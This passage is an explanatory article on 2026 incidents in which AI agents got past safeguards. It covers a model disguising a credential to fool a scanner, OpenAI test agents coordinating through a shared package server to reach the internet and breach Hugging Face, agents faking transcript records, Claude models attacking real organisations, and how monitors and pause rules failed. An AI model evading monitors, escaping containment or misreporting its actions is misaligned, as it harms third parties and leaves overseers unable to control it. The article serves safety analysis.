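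OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it, and several later records build on it. Compensating actions cannot undo this kind of effect.

In another task, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the server that evaluated them. A scanner blocked its first attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then disguised the credential so the scanner would not recognise it, and openly wrote that this was the purpose.

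Many of the steps in such a run would pass a check that examined each one alone. A gate that keeps a record of earlier steps can handle a sequence if somebody has written a rule for it, such as a ban on sending anything after reading a certain file. Here nobody had foreseen the sequence, and the telling sign was a refusal followed by an altered version of the same attempt.

Weak signs also add up over a run. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is working around a limit, and that a certain kind of odd step is twice as likely in such a run as in an ordinary one. One odd step raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, which is far too low to justify a refusal. Ten independent odd steps multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and raise the probability to about 51%. Steps in one run are seldom independent, so the real figure would usually be lower, but a check that judges each action separately never arrives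 at a probability above 0.2%. Most of the ten steps will already have taken effect by the time the evidence is strong enough, so irreversible actions still need their own gate.

OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole run. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The user wants the job finished, so this check has the same weakness as ordinary permission prompts. OpenAI also turned the observed failures into new tests. It had found that its models got worse at remembering their instructions as runs grew longer, so it trained the model to retain them.

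OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill, and it did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI gives no figures for catches or false alarms, and a replayed run does not always repeat the original mistake. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

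OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026. That day, its security staff concluded that other OpenAI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The Hugging Face breach

Those agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers, system prompts and Auto-review that guard its products. The main protection left was containment. Each agent ran in a sandbox without internet access, and a security tool monitored the research network. The agents could reach one shared service, a server from which they installed software packages.

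According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used this server to leave messages for one another and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They then found credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had assumed that the agents were isolated from one another and from the outside world, but the one server they shared gave them access to both.

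The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI had received three warnings by then.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board or grasp its significance |
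| 27 June | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were communicating through the package server | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server | They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known flaws, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert reported unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the test and linked it to the breach the next day |

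Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. It learned of its agents' involvement nine days after they first entered Hugging Face's production systems, and 55 days after agents had first used the package server to reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

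The June alarm worked, in that it led responders to the right test and they identified the message board. But the run would continue unless somebody decided to stop it, and nobody did. Like a restart that brings back the same conditions, the July repair rebuilt the server but left the same persistent agents working on the same apparently impossible tasks. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On 8 July the agents were on the internet again by another route.

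OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reverses the default for the company's most severe alerts. Responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on tools that would end a test if nobody responds. It removed the package server from that research environment and put risky workloads behind two separate layers of network isolation. It no longer lets its strongest models train or take tests with tools unless a monitor reads their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before they act.

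OpenAI already had such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done. An alert on 9 or 10 July would also have come almost two weeks after the June alert, which had not stopped the test.

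A second estimate is that the production harness and system prompt can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. If that reduction applied evenly to the roughly 700 agents that joined this attack, about seven would remain, and it took only one agent to start the main message board.

### What METR confirmed and what it could not check

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board, where it found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also confirmed that both models OpenAI had named took part and that the agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July.

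METR and OpenAI differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI's report says the agents were looking for solutions to copy, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked. Many could already produce the correct flag by cheating, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. The scorer contained no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. A filter that only protected the answers might not have removed the motive for the attack.

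The two reports also seem to disagree about whether agents falsified records. OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. METR estimates that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents made it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran, always in small trials. The statements may concern different records. The possibility of falsified records is serious for anyone designing a monitor, because a monitor that reads one evaluates a command that never ran.

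METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI set the period METR examined and could remove non-public information from the text, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The investigators spent six days on site and took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They needed a model to read the transcripts. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and found errors in its work.

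### Tests that were not sealed

In Anthropic's incidents, the models already had internet access, so they did not have to break out to get it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises, built by the partner company Irregular, in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a flag. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The machines were actually online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company knew.

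OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 past runs. Anthropic found six in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. In four, a real company shared its name with the fictional target, and Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and several hundred rows of production data. In the fifth, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. In the sixth, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

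The earliest of these runs dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months to find it. The two organisations Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing, but the registry's own security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour. A public registry has to expect hostile uploads from anyone, whereas Anthropic and Irregular were relying on isolation they had not tested.

Anthropic's later alignment assessment adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search missed because it overlooked a set of transcripts. The incident went undetected for about seven months. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

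The assessment also revises Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July, the company called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had written that they took the real systems for part of the exercise. It now says it relied too heavily on those statements. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run with clearer signs that the internet was real, it behaved much as before until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued the attack in most of its reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A clear statement of scope might therefore have prevented some of the harm, but probably not all of it.

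Anthropic then tested its monitors on the three original incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught this behaviour, and auto mode's reviewer would have blocked two of the three. One monitor, which reads the chain of thought after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true. Anthropic cites this risk as its reason for withholding the agent's text from auto mode's reviewer.

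Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. For most tests, the company had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, too late to stop anything. A classifier now looks for attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. If it flags any, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Before each evaluation, partners must confirm that the sandbox is sealed and that the task has a solution.

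Prompts must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than facts, such as "You do not have internet access". If the stated fact is wrong and the model finds a connection, it has some reason to think the connection is part of the simulation. The instruction applies however the system is configured.

Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, disputed Anthropic's account in a letter. He argued that nothing in the account suggested the company would have found the incidents without OpenAI's disclosure, and that outsiders could not test its claims about production safeguards while it withheld the logs. He had also asked whether Anthropic could affirm that there were only three incidents, and there turned out to be more. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can now check one of the runs.

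### The run that OpenAI stopped in September

A similar incident occurred soon after OpenAI introduced its new controls. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run on 20 September got past a filter on its network access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced that it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. The Associated Press (2026) instead tied the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

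Later that month, Reuters (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised.

In June, one test continued even though agents were on a forbidden network path. In September, one agent's run was stopped because of its access to a chatbot, and the company then halted far more work. A general pause also blocks harmless work, but it does not require anyone to find every open route first. The filter's failure shows that the summer's repairs had left some routes open.

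### Sorting the faults

| Fault | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| The action fell outside the check | Replit's agent could write to the live database without passing a gate. OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw in a sandbox, a shared server and a gap in a network filter |
| Someone was wrong about the state of the system | Anthropic and Irregular thought the test machines were offline. Replit's agent told its user that a rollback would not work |
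| A rule was missing | Replit had no enforced freeze. Anthropic's prompts did not say which systems were in scope. OpenAI's scanner did not recognise a disguised credential |
| An alarm did not stop the run | OpenAI's June alert went to staff who let the test continue |
| Detection came late | OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the breach. Anthropic took about three months in one case and seven in another |

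The Hugging Face breach had every fault in the table. OpenAI also resumed testing on a rebuilt server that was still open to attack, and it had no clear rule about which signs of misbehaviour required someone to stop a run. The faults can cause one another. For example, nobody at Anthropic was watching for internet traffic from machines they wrongly believed were offline, which made late detection likely.

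A single repair would have achieved more in some cases than in others. A gate on database writes would have been enough to save Lemkin's data. At OpenAI, closing the known flaws on 5 July delayed the agents by a few days at most, because they found others. When a capable agent keeps searching for a way out, the power to stop it matters more than any single repair. Ending OpenAI's test on 27 June and keeping it stopped would have prevented the breach, since the attack came from a later round of the same test.

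Complete mediation would have helped in most of these cases, but it is hard to verify in advance. The package server was a permitted service that did something its operators had not intended. Gu and Zhu's proof applies only if every consequential action goes through the gate, and an engineer who lists the possible routes will miss any that depend on an undiscovered flaw.

### What incident reports leave out

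These cases became public as much by chance as by intention. Hugging Face noticed its own breach, Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and Lemkin had an audience. When a gate refuses a destructive command, there is usually no incident to report. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from these cases about how checks fail, but little about how often they fail.

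Anthropic's figures are little help to an operator who wants to know the rate of harmful runs. Six harmful runs among 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but counting the seven runs now known against all 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives about one in 69 million. A useful rate would count only runs in which the internet was open and the model could not reach its intended target, and Anthropic has not published how many there were. The breaches also happened in hacking tests with safeguards switched off, so they give no estimate for an agent that handles refunds.

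Most of the accounts come from the companies whose checks failed. These companies have the logs, but they also have an interest in favourable explanations, and Anthropic's first explanation stood for only a few weeks. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether training reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI's own review found that training had rewarded some similar behaviour, but neither question was within the scope of METR's six days at OpenAI. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR's investigators access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.
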